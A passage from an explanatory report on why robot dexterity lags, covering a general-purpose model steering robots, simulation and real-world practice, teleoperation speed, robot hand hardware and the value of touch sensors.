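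Direct control is also expensive. On the ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra used about 23 million tokens per attempt on its own and about 12 million when π0.5 proposed the movements. Roughly 98 percent of the direct-control tokens were earlier material that the software resent at every turn, which providers bill at a lower price. Even with this discount, Wang and colleagues' best version cost at least $12.53 per attempt, or about $29 per completed task at its 43 percent success rate. Each attempt involves at most 20 seconds of robot movement. Prices may fall quickly, but for now a reasoning model is better suited to occasional corrections than to steering every movement.

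### Which parts of skill carry over?

The ability to choose what to do carries over best from general-purpose models to robot control. Zhou and colleagues sorted 164 tasks from five benchmarks by what they require. Astra succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at tasks that depend on understanding the instruction and 36 percent of attempts at tasks that depend on precision. The pooled figures exaggerate the gap, because many of the precision tasks come from a benchmark with multi-fingered hands on which Astra did poorly in general. But Astra also did better on the instruction tasks within every benchmark that has both kinds. On RoboDojo, for example, it succeeded in 31 percent of attempts at instruction tasks and 16 percent of attempts at precision tasks.

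The ability to locate objects carries over to robot tasks with an accuracy of a few centimetres. In three examples where Zhou and colleagues compared Astra's distance estimates with the true values, the average errors were 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres. That is accurate enough to pick up a bowl, but much too coarse for the millimetre clearances in Xu and colleagues' peg experiments unless the robot can correct itself as it gets closer.

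Astra can often correct itself. Zhang and colleagues interfered with the robot on eight pick-up tasks that Astra could already do. It succeeded in all eight when they turned the camera images upside down, four when they reversed the directions of its commands, and three when they displaced every movement at random by an average of 10 centimetres. In one of the tasks with reversed commands, Astra detected that it had forward and back the wrong way round and adjusted.

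*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied recovery over repeated attempts (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Six general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried 18 RoboDojo tasks for up to 17 rounds each. They could rewrite their code and notes between rounds, but their weights stayed fixed. Astra eventually solved 15 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. In a separate test on six tasks, Astra succeeded in 15 of 36 later attempts when it kept its records and in 3 of 36 when each attempt started afresh, so it was learning from failure and not just getting more chances. Without the simulator's feedback on how each attempt had gone, it succeeded in only 5 of 36, and a robot in a home has no simulator to provide that feedback.

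Li and colleagues compared the models' robot results with their scores on 17 public benchmarks to find out which general abilities predict this kind of progress. Spatial reasoning scores best predicted results on the first attempt, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Perception scores best predicted the final score and recovery from failure, also at 0.94. Coding scores predicted little, with correlations of 0.37 or less. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Astra on some coding tests but was by far the worst of the six models with a robot.

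These results are suggestive at best. With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings match except for one swapped pair of neighbours, and Li and colleagues calculated 20 such correlations. A plain average of all four groups of abilities reproduced the order of the final scores exactly, so it is hard to tell whether the scores reflect a specific ability or how good the model is overall. The paper calls this an observational scaling law but has no data on training computation, so it can't show how much more computation a given improvement on robots would require.

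General pre-training has helped least with finger control. Galbot compared Astra with policies that had learned each task by trial and error, testing how steadily they could rotate an object in a simulated hand. The trained policies kept a cylinder within about 6 degrees of the moving target 77 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for Astra. Astra and the trained policy both held on to a rectangular block throughout all five runs, but Astra turned it too slowly and was on target only 4 percent of the time. To keep an object turning, some fingers have to let go and move while the others support it, and Astra mostly kept the grip it had. The comparison is not quite even, since Astra received different observations and often made decisions less frequently. But Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness on household tasks for a humanoid with multi-fingered hands, where Astra succeeded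 in 19 percent of attempts and the best trained policy in 60.5 percent.

Epoch AI's counting rule counts all the computation that went into Astra, a leading general-purpose model, towards any robot it controls. Under Astra's control, a robot was better than trained policies at following unusual instructions, but not at turning a block in its fingers. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that robots simply lack total computation. More computation of the same kind may still help, as the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra shows that progress can be sudden. For now, policies with far less general training do better at finger control because they were trained on it.

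Some of the gap is due to missing information rather than a lack of skill. Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on five simulated tasks that depend on touch, such as plugging in an HDMI cable, with 100 attempts in each condition. Astra succeeded in 14 percent of attempts with cameras alone, 30 percent when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50 percent when it received the forces as written numbers instead of images.

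## Can computation produce the missing data?

Policies control fingers best when trained directly on that skill, but the web and videos of people don't provide enough suitable training data. Developers are therefore trying to generate more with computers. If this worked for every skill, more compute could solve the shortage of robot data. So far, simulated experience has mostly helped robots move a gripper to the right place. Some of the clearest recent gains in precise contact have come from practice on real robots, where time and human effort matter more than compute.

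### Trial and error in a simulator

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Developers can run thousands of copies at once and restart any of them instantly, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the task. The policy tries actions, a program gives the results a score called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

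The best-known example is a five-fingered robot hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. In OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a standard solving program chose the moves, so the policy only had to learn to turn the cube and its faces. According to the accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the policy gained points for bringing the cube closer to the target position and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping it.

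Training ran for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The policy had about 13,000 years (114 million hours) of simulated practice on a single task, over 200 times as much as all the recordings Generalist AI had in April 2026. Epoch AI's compute estimates leave out the compute used to run simulations like these.

The real hand solved the cube in 60 percent of attempts when the scramble took 15 face rotations to undo, and in 20 percent when it took 26. If every rotation were equally likely to fail, the hand would have got each one right about 94 to 97 percent of the time. OpenAI had solved the cube in simulation in July 2017, more than two years earlier. Most of the project went into getting the skill to work on the real hand, because friction and elasticity are very hard to measure and model for such complicated objects.

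OpenAI's solution was to randomise the simulator's physics. The policy practised on many versions with different friction, gravity, cube sizes and delays, so that the real world would be one more variation. At first, engineers chose the ranges by hand. For the cube, software started with a single version and widened the range of each property whenever the policy did well enough. The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to the physics it encountered during an attempt.

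OpenAI tested the effect of this on a simpler task, turning a block to one target position after another. The table shows the average number of successes in a row, capped at 50.

| How the physics varied | Training time | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, longest run | not reported | 46.7 | 32.0 |

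The first two policies had the same training time and settings and did about equally well in simulation, but one did five times better on the real hand. Further training at a larger scale improved the real result much more than the simulated one. Extra compute can partly make up for an inaccurate simulator by preparing the policy for a wider range of physics, but not for effects the simulator leaves out. The results are rough because each policy had only ten real trials. The skill was also fragile. A policy that had averaged 18.8 successes in OpenAI's earlier work averaged only 4.0 when the team ran it again, probably because the hardware had changed.

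Reinforcement learning is still a strong method for multi-fingered hands. In Galbot's test of turning objects in the fingers, policies trained this way did far better than GPT-6 Astra. But the hand in that test was simulated too, so the result doesn't show how much of the skill would transfer to a real one.

### Why walking came first

Robots learned to walk in simulation well before they could learn most kinds of handling that way, partly because walking tolerates errors in the physics. A robot whose foot slips slightly more than the simulator predicted can recover on the next step, but one whose fingertip slips may drop the object. The ground is also usually firm, while many household tasks involve cloth, cables or food, which bend and stretch in ways that take a lot of computation to simulate even roughly. Hugging Face ruled out simulation for shirt folding for this reason. MIT Technology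 Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* reports that transfer from simulation generally gets harder as the robot and the task become more complex.

Walking also takes less human work to set up in simulation than handling objects does. One reward, for moving at the requested speed without falling, works on almost any terrain, and a short program can generate endless uneven ground. For handling, engineers have to model each object's shape, weight and moving parts, and decide what counts as progress on each task.

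Designing a reward takes considerable judgement. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) designed a reward scale by hand for each type of task. Their pick-and-place reward gives up to 0.2 points for approaching the object, 0.2 for grasping it and up to 0.55 for lifting it 8 centimetres. Carrying it to the goal raises the total to at most 0.9, while finishing the task earns 5 points. They made the final reward much larger because otherwise the policy learns to collect partial credit instead of finishing. The goal condition also has to hold for at least half a second, so that the policy can't score by passing through the right position.

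### How much does simulation help a real robot?

Pikus and colleagues at Luma AI started with a 27-billion-parameter image-and-text model. Like Astra, it controls two arms with simple grippers by choosing where each gripper should go. Before any further training, its plans had the right objects, destination and order in 95 percent of simulated test scenes, but only 36 percent of its movement commands were correct. It often commanded an impossible position or closed the gripper above the object.

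They then trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks, such as stacking and turning objects over. After a short period of reinforcement learning, they collected the model's successful attempts and trained it to imitate them. For tasks the model had never solved, the software returned the simulator to a promising moment in an earlier attempt and tried different continuations until one worked. A longer period of reinforcement learning followed.

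Afterwards, 85 percent of the model's movement commands were correct. On ten real tasks, it succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, up from 5, although it had trained on no real robot data. Astra also succeeded in 29 of 30 trials with the same software, but it took 397 seconds and cost $4.87 per task, compared with 146 seconds and $0.29 for the model.

In this case, computation produced useful data. When Pikus and colleagues trained the model on 455 of its own successes, it solved 17 percent of a separate set of simulated tasks. With 3,900 successes, gathered by running reinforcement learning for longer, it solved 58 percent. The final round of practice raised that to 74 percent.

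However, contact mattered less in these tasks than in most dexterous work. The model received each object's location from depth cameras and output positions rather than forces, so errors in the simulated friction probably did little harm. The robot also lowered a test tube into a rack, passed a tube between its arms and made a winning chess move, but the paper presents these as single examples, which don't show how reliably the robot can do them.

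Kripner and Straka measured how far simulation can replace human demonstrations. They recreated their chess set-up in a simulator, including a scan of the king and the measured positions of the board and cameras. A program then generated demonstrations with small errors and corrections, like a person's, because perfectly regular movements would have given the policy too little variety to learn from. They trained π0.5 on 10,000 of these demonstrations and then on real ones. The table shows successes in 25 trials on the real arm.

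| Real demonstrations | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 | 7 |
| 128 | 2 | 18 |
| 256 | 5 to 10 | 14 to 17 |

The ranges in the last row cover different lengths of training. With simulation, 32 real demonstrations gave about the same result as 256 without it, so the simulated data replaced roughly seven-eighths of the real data at that level of skill. The simulated training also used many more updates, which may account for part of the gain. Simulation didn't remove the need for real data, since success more than doubled between 32 and 128 real demonstrations.

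Once a simulator is good enough for the task, compute can become the main limit. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained policies on two video games, using small runs to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The best model size grew roughly as C^0.44, where C is the training computation. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as much experience. A simulator can generate that extra experience with more computation alone, while a real robot would need more hours of operation to collect it.

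These were games with exact rules, so the result may not carry over to robots. Even in one of the games, the best model size temporarily shrank as compute grew, and Zheng, Lyle and colleagues argue that such scaling laws don't exist for every environment. For simple gripper tasks, more simulation and more compute should still bring gains. For cloth or tight-fitting parts, the simulator's accuracy and the work of building scenes are likely to limit progress before compute does.

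### Generated images and learned simulators

Some developers avoid physics simulation and generate only what the robot would see. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) describes Real2Render2Real, a system that needs a scan of the objects and one video of a person doing the task. The software tracks the object's path in the video, adapts it to new starting and finishing positions, and draws a robot arm carrying out the motion. Because the software places the arm in every frame, each frame comes with its matching action, and nobody has to label anything.

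After about ten minutes of human work, this method can use one consumer graphics card to produce recordings 27 times as fast as a person steering a robot. Policies improved as Fu increased the number of synthetic recordings from 50 to 1,000. If eight synthetic recordings were worth one teleoperated recording, the rate Shaip reports for simulated data, one card would still replace more than three operators. But the object follows its planned path and can't slip, bend or jam, so the recordings contain no information about how hard to grip or what to do when a grasp fails.

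A video model can produce more varied scenes. It takes a starting image and an instruction and generates a video of a robot doing the task. The video doesn't come with a record of the robot's actions, so developers need another model to infer which action would have led from each frame to the next. They can train that model on real robot recordings, where the actions are known, or use latent actions, as with video of people. Both steps can introduce errors. A generated hand may lift a cup without quite touching it, and the inferred actions would then teach the policy a grasp that doesn't work.

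Generating video also takes far more compute than rendering a scanned object. NVIDIA's largest Cosmos model took far more compute to train than GR00T-N1, the robot model it helped supply with data. NVIDIA can reuse its video models for many robots, so it doesn't have to repeat that training for each one, but it still has to run a large network for every new video.

A world model can also serve as a simulator. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next view, and the policy responds to that view. The model learns from recordings how things move, so nobody has to program the physics of cloth or friction by hand. But small errors build up over a long task, much as they do in imitation learning. In the RoboJEPA experiments, larger world models made better predictions, so compute helps here too.

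Realism is the harder limit, and it depends on the recordings the model learned from. If those recordings rarely show a plug catching on the edge of a socket, the model has little basis for predicting what happens next. Generating more video from the model would give a policy more combinations of familiar events, but no new measurements of contact.

### Practice on real robots

When a real robot practices a task, the physics is automatically right, and the mistakes are the ones its policy actually makes. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trains a policy on such practice. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake, which Physical Intelligence calls coaching.

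A failed attempt usually contains many good movements and a few bad ones, so the method has to tell them apart. A second network, the value function, looks at each moment and predicts how many steps remain until the task is finished. The method then scores each action by its advantage:

A = R + V(later) − V(now)

V is minus the predicted number of remaining steps, and R is minus the number of steps taken between the two predictions. Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot made more progress than expected. If the robot had dropped a part and the prediction had risen to 300, the advantage would be −210.

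Training software labels an action "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, except that it always labels human corrections positive. The policy then trains on all the attempts, with the label as an extra input. On the robot, the software sets this input to "positive", so the policy can learn from failures without imitating them.

Practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate on both. The robot succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every task except the varied laundry. In a separate test, it had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97 percent of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections.

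The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues collected 300 attempts per round on four robots. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so each robot worked for at most about four hours per round. For box assembly, they collected 960 attempts per round with a limit of ten minutes each, or up to 160 robot-hours. The completion rate for boxes fell after the first round, then doubled after the second.

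Collecting more practice attempts does not by itself guarantee a better policy. Kripner and Straka ran their chess policy in simulation for 1,000 attempts in one experiment and 10,000 in another, then trained on the results in several ways, including a version of Physical Intelligence's method. None of these approaches did measurably better than training on the original demonstrations alone. Their version of Physical Intelligence's method lacked human corrections and had not used advantage labels in pre-training, so it isn't a full test of that method.

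### Seconds of skill, hours of work

Physical Intelligence's next method concentrates practice on the hardest few seconds of a task, such as inserting a plug. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large policy fixed and trains a small network to adjust the policy's actions during those seconds. The small network receives a compressed summary of the large policy's internal representation of the scene. It is small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot, and it learns more from each attempt by reusing each recorded moment several times, which takes some extra computation.

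The robot's success rate at the critical part of driving in a tiny screw rose from 20 to 65 percent. It could already plug in an Ethernet cable reliably, but its median attempt fell from 228 control steps (about 4.6 seconds) to 66 (about 1.3 seconds). The operators who recorded the demonstrations took 146 steps, and half of the robot's final attempts were faster than any of theirs. The robot also learned to press and wiggle the connector when it got stuck, which no demonstration showed.

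This method is a promising way to address the steep rise in demonstrations needed for tight tolerances in the peg experiments. Those experiments measured imitation, but a policy that practises can discover a technique its demonstrators didn't use. The method still needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task before practice began.

Compute was not the main constraint. The robots practised each of the four tasks for between 15 minutes and 5 hours. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that the Ethernet training took two hours, of which only 15 minutes produced robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest, and a faster computer wouldn't reduce the time needed to pull the cable out and put it back. People also had to judge each attempt, step in when the robot got stuck, and decide when the small network should take over.

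More robots can gather experience faster. *Learning while Deploying* (May 2026) trained a single policy on the shared experience of 16 two-armed robots and reports an average success rate of 95 percent on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) went further, using 96 robots and no expert corrections. Operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

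The resulting policies succeeded in 93.3 to 99.2 percent of trials on five tasks, with 120 trials per task on robots that had not collected any of the training data. On packing phones, success rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, which eliminated more than 90 percent of the failures. In Xiaomi's experiments, using ten times as much general pre-training data eliminated only about half of the failures. Practising the task itself therefore seems to be a much better way to make a policy reliable, though each new task needs its own practice.

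Larger fleets generally did better when the time per robot was held fixed. A company can therefore replace months of practice on one robot with days on a hundred, if it can pay for the robots and the people who reset them. Robots that could reset their own scenes and judge their own attempts would need less human work, but each attempt would still take as long as the movement.

### Checking actions before taking them

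A robot can also use extra computation while it works, by considering several actions and choosing the best. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system called CoVer. Before the robot starts, an image-and-text model rewrites the instruction in eight ways. The policy then proposes five action chunks for each wording, and a separate network, the verifier, scores how well each of the 40 chunks matches the original instruction. The system picks the wording with the highest average score, then the best chunk for that wording.

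The paper compares adding the verifier to the original π0 policy with training the policy further on the same rewritten instructions. On familiar simulated tasks, further training raised π0's success rate only from 41.5 to 44 percent. Adding the verifier instead produced a success rate 15 percentage points higher than further training did, and 12 points higher in scenes with unfamiliar objects and clutter. It also used much less training compute. The paper's headline gains of 22 and 13 points appear to come from combining the two methods.

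The tests used deliberately awkward instructions, which favours a system that rewrites them. Much of the gain came from choosing the right object rather than handling it better. With the stronger π0.5 policy, CoVer raised success at a pan-cleaning task from 10.7 to 33.3 percent, but at stacking blocks only from zero to 0.7 percent, or one success in 150 trials.

Checking candidate actions may also take too long. On one consumer graphics card, proposing and scoring one candidate takes 63 milliseconds, and choosing among 16 takes 453. At the same rate, choosing among 40 would take a little over a second, which is far too slow to react to a slip. Faster chips would shorten this time, so compute does limit how many actions a robot can consider.

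For dexterous work, the verifier's training data is probably the more important limit. Kwok and colleagues trained it only on successful demonstrations, using actions from other recordings as the wrong answers. It can learn that reaching for the cup doesn't match an instruction about the plate, but its training data includes no examples labelled as a grip that is slightly too weak. Training it to recognise one would require recordings of failed grasps, which robots mostly produce by practising.

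## How much of the lag comes from hands, touch and wear?

Hardware explains much of why robots are slow and weak, but much less of why they fail at everyday jobs such as tidying up and pouring. People can usually do those jobs by controlling a robot remotely, though it takes them several times as long as with their own hands. Hardware limits robots more in work that needs a strong grip, fine touch or years of continuous use.

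### What people can do with a robot's body

If a skilled person can do a task by steering a robot, the robot's body is good enough for it. In the online discussion *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, one contributor uses this test to argue that software is the bottleneck. Teleoperated robots can already fold sheets and move around cluttered rooms, so a program that steered them as well as a person does would quickly make them profitable. Another contributor objects that affordable robots are fragile, slow and hard to maintain.

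Measurements support the first contributor on what robots can do and the second on how fast they do it. In *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026), seven people controlled a robot arm and a multi-fingered hand through a phone strapped to the wrist. After two minutes of practice, all seven could do all three tasks. In *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people did two tasks both with grippers worn on their hands and by steering a two-armed robot with matching grippers, in random order. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) reports how long people took to move eye-surgery instruments directly and remotely. The table gives average times in seconds, with medians for the eye-surgery task.

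| Task | Bare hands or hand-held tool | Worn gripper | Steering a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects, six times | 23 | | 74.0 |
| Pressing marked piano keys | 21 | | 75.8 |
| Opening an egg box and emptying it | 7 | | 18.7 |
| Tidying sofa pillows | | 8.4 | 35.3 to 52.1 |
| Pouring from one wine glass to another | | 6.7 | 29.1 to 36.9 |
| Guiding an eye-surgery instrument | 37.2 | | 111.0 |

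Doing a task by steering a robot takes roughly three to six times as long as doing it by hand. The simple gripper causes only part of the delay, because participants in Tao and colleagues' study were fast when they wore one.

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (2024), which introduced the handheld gripper, compares it with a bare hand and a steered robot. When arranging cups, a person using the two-fingered gripper worked at 48 percent of bare-hand speed, so replacing the hand roughly halved the speed. Replacing the person's arm with a steered robot cut it further, to less than a third of the speed with the gripper. In a throwing task, the gripper reached 64 percent of bare-hand speed, while the steered robot had no successes in 15 minutes.

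Better gripper design can recover some of the lost speed. The original handheld gripper has a pistol grip, which keeps the user's fingers away from where the jaws meet. In *YUBI*, Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues (2026) built one in which the thumb and fingers move the jaws directly. Ten beginners were 1.4 to 4.2 times as fast with it on five tasks, and about three times as likely to pick up the smallest of six sizes of nut. Both devices have only two jaws, so the number of jaws can't explain the difference.

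### Why a failed test proves little

A robot can seem incapable of a task when the problem is the device used to control it. In *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), three beginners operated the same robots with different controls. With virtual-reality controllers, they succeeded in 2 of 94 attempts to move two fragile chips without breaking them. With scissor-like handles that matched the opening of the robot's gripper, they succeeded in 65 of 97.

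The effect is just as large for multi-fingered hands. *DexDirect* (2026) reports that ten people produced 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 in the same time using Rayyan and colleagues' phone interface and 28 using a system that tracks the operator's hand by camera. According to *TypeTele* (2025), people couldn't use scissors or a spray bottle through a robot hand that simply copied their finger positions, but could with an interface built around standard types of grip.

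Much of the operator's handicap comes from the missing sense of touch. *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026) describes a wearable device that passes the robot's joint forces to the operator. On a box-flipping task, this feedback raised the number of demonstrations per minute 3.3-fold, to 71 percent of the rate for people working directly. Practice also helped in the eye-surgery test, where the gap between remote and direct control shrank by about 27 seconds with each attempt. The test included only four attempts, far too few to make anyone skilled.

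A policy can also do better than a person steering the robot. *SLIM* (2025) had people and a trained policy control the same four-legged robot with an arm, and the policy was faster and more accurate. The people often ran out of time because they misjudged distances through a single camera or let a cube slip. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) found that turning an object within the fingers was hard to do by plain teleoperation, but a controller trained by trial and error did it reliably with the same kind of hand.

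Success in the test is therefore much better evidence than failure. Keeping the steering device and changing the hand is a stronger way to show that the body matters. *Ruka-v2* (2026) did this with ten people, comparing a robot hand with a newer version that added a movable wrist and fingers that spread sideways. The new hand cut the average time by 51 percent and raised the success rate by 21 percent. The gain may be smaller on other work, because the tasks included pulling a pen out of a holder, which suits fingers that spread.

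### Robot hands in numbers

A degree of freedom is one independent direction of movement, such as bending a single joint. Rayyan and colleagues' app represents the human hand with 21 degrees of freedom, and several robot hands now come close to that number. Most of the figures below come from *DexRemo* (2026). The DexHand figures come from *DexLink Hand* (2026), the Unitree hand figures from the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), and the MIDAS Hand figures from Ramos and Hong's *MIDAS Hand* (2026).

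| Hand | Degrees of freedom | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow Hand | 20 | $300,000 |
| Allegro Hand, four fingers | 16 | $16,000 |
| DexHand 021 | 19 | $16,000 |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | $6,500 |
| Inspire Hand | 6 | $5,000 |
| MIDAS Hand | 13 | under $3,000 in parts |
| LEAP Hand | 16 | $2,000 |
| Pixel's gripper | 1 | under $200 in parts |

The Shadow Hand's price is uncertain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), another survey, notes that the six-figure prices come from other researchers' tables because the manufacturer doesn't publish one. Still, a hand with about as many joints as a human hand can now cost no more than a used car.

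Touch is much further behind. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* gives examples of robot hands with 17 and 94 sensors. The MIDAS Hand is a big improvement, with 283 sensing points that each measure force in three directions, but that is still only one for every 60 human receptors. Many research hands have no touch sensors, including the hand used most often in the 104 papers in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that name the hand they used.

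Robot hands are also weak. An average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, but Inference Magazine puts the limit at 9 kilograms for a hand NASA built and 4 for the Shadow Hand. One reason is that electric motors lose a lot of performance when engineers shrink them to fit in a finger. Some designs put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons, which makes the forearm bulky.

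Simple grippers avoid much of this problem. Tao and colleagues' gripper weighs 680 grams and closes with a force of over 90 newtons, about the weight of 9 kilograms. In half of their pull tests, the gripper still held the object at 100 newtons, where they stopped to protect the arm. The arm is rated for only 3 kilograms, so it limits what the robot can lift more than the gripper does. A DexHand 021 weighs 1 kilogram, which would use up a third of that arm's capacity.

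The steering test doesn't measure wear, because each person does a task only a few times. A hand that closes once every ten seconds through an eight-hour shift closes about 720,000 times in a working year. At one grasp per block, GEN-1's run of 1,800 packed blocks would equal about five hours of such work. Brooks writes in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial use, and that factories still mostly use two-jawed grippers and suction cups.

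### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots. In September 2025, he argued that humanoids will not learn dexterity from video of people, the approach Figure and Tesla were trying. He starts from machine learning's successes in speech, images and text. In each case, he says, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited learning, using technology developed to carry information between people. Speech recognition, for example, draws on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a voice a listener needs.

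People have never had a way to record touch, send it to someone else or play it back, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal matter. Each fingertip has about 1,000 receptors, with separate types for pressure, stretching and the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Video leaves all of this out. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

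He cites two films from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches, fumbles and takes four times as long.

The films show that touch makes people faster and surer, but the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips. She could see, feel with the rest of her hand and sense her muscle force, and she had presumably had little practice working that way. She slowed down about as much as people do when steering robots, who also can't feel what they touch. This is only one person and one task, but it suggests that a robot without fingertip sensors could still do such tasks, though slowly and clumsily.

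Later results count partly against Brooks. Figure's humanoid has since made beds and folded towels in unfamiliar homes after pre-training on video, and NVIDIA's robot has unscrewed bottle caps. But both companies also needed recordings from robots, so neither has shown that video alone is enough. Brooks also quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who observes that towels and T-shirts are forgiving. They need little force, a simple pinch and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, and a camera can see whether the grasp is good. Success with towels is therefore weak evidence about matches. (Brooks isn't a neutral judge, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.)

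### Contact without touch sensors

Shen and colleagues' results are better evidence on this point, because their tasks depend on contact. A robot with two-jawed grippers had to move fragile chips, insert a tube, wash a dish and open a zipped pouch. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 handheld demonstrations of each task, and it succeeded in 78 percent of trials (22 per task). The model received camera images and the positions of the arms and grippers, but no force or touch readings.

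People still used touch in those demonstrations, because the handheld device passes the force at its jaws straight to their hands. They could feel a chip and stop squeezing before it broke. The recordings contain the resulting movements, so a policy can copy a gentle grip without measuring its force.

Tao and colleagues' design adds force information to the data in another way. The worn gripper's fingertips are slightly softer than the robot's, so they compress more when a person squeezes an object, and the device records a narrower opening. The robot then tries to close slightly further and so grips more firmly. The robot's fingers also have a flexible surface that visibly bends under load, which lets the wrist camera act as a crude touch sensor. Ordinary video of bare hands provides neither kind of information, so Brooks's objection applies to it much more strongly than to handheld-gripper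 data.

### How much touch adds

Several studies from 2026 have added touch sensors and measured the difference. The best controlled is *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), which kept the demonstrations, policy design and training settings the same on three tasks with a lot of contact. Adding wrist cameras to a policy that had only wider camera views raised its success rate by 18 to 28 percentage points, while adding two cheap touch sensors instead raised it by 32 to 60 points.

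*Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) tested five tasks, including turning a page and screwing in a light bulb. The full policy used touch readings and was also trained to predict future ones. It succeeded in 70 percent of trials, compared with 42 percent without the prediction training and 26 percent with neither. More of the gain came from training the policy to predict touch than from giving it touch readings, though the exact split is uncertain because each task had only ten trials.

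The same study shows that touch data can be scarce even when the sensors exist. The researchers kept the number of robot demonstrations fixed and added recordings of people that included touch. On three of the tasks, average success rose from zero with no recordings to 29 percent with 500 and 84 percent with 1,000. The largest gain came from the last recordings added, so more would probably have helped.

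Other gains are smaller. On four tasks, including peeling an apple and plugging in a charger, the policy in the study of in-hand rotation succeeded 34 percent of the time with force readings and 23 percent without. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra also did better with touch, especially when it received the forces as numbers. Researchers choose tasks where they expect touch to matter, so these results are weak evidence of the gain on laundry or tidying.

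Brooks is right that touch matters for dexterous work, but a policy may not need a huge amount of touch data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) added touch to a model that had been pre-trained without it. The resulting model succeeded in 71 percent of trials on four real-world tasks, compared with 63 percent for a competing model pre-trained on touch.

Some robots may need touch sensors only during training. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used touch to train a policy that then worked from images alone and inserted a simulated tube in 92 percent of trials. Success fell to 58 percent when the researchers altered the camera conditions, which wouldn't affect a fingertip sensor. Fan and Guo (2026), in *PredTac*, similarly train a model to predict touch from images, because physical sensors are costly to buy, calibrate and maintain. Both methods still require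 collecting touch data for training.

### How hardware makes data scarce

People record fewer demonstrations when they work through a slow robot. In Shen and colleagues' tests, people averaged 17.8 successful demonstrations in ten minutes with the handheld device and 8.4 when they used it to steer a robot. In earlier contact tasks in *MimicTouch* (2023), people demonstrating directly with touch sensors made 104 usable recordings an hour. Steering a robot with a desktop controller yielded 19 an hour, and more than half of the attempts failed.

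But a policy can learn more from each demonstration recorded on a robot. Shen and colleagues' policy succeeded in 70.5 percent of trials after 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task, compared with 42 percent after 25 handheld ones and 59 percent after 50. By interpolation, matching the teleoperated result would take 75 to 80 handheld demonstrations. At the measured speeds, those would take about 43 minutes to record, compared with 30 minutes for the 25 teleoperated ones. In this test, the handheld device didn't save any human time, but it let people record demonstrations without a robot.

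That advantage is mostly financial. Ohkawa and colleagues collected 54,560 hours of recordings at 44 desks in six months. Their grippers cost under $200 each to build, so two for every desk would cost less than $18,000, excluding the tracking equipment. That is about 6 percent of the reported price of one Shadow Hand. People are also cautious about putting an expensive hand through the rough, repetitive contact that a policy needs to learn from.

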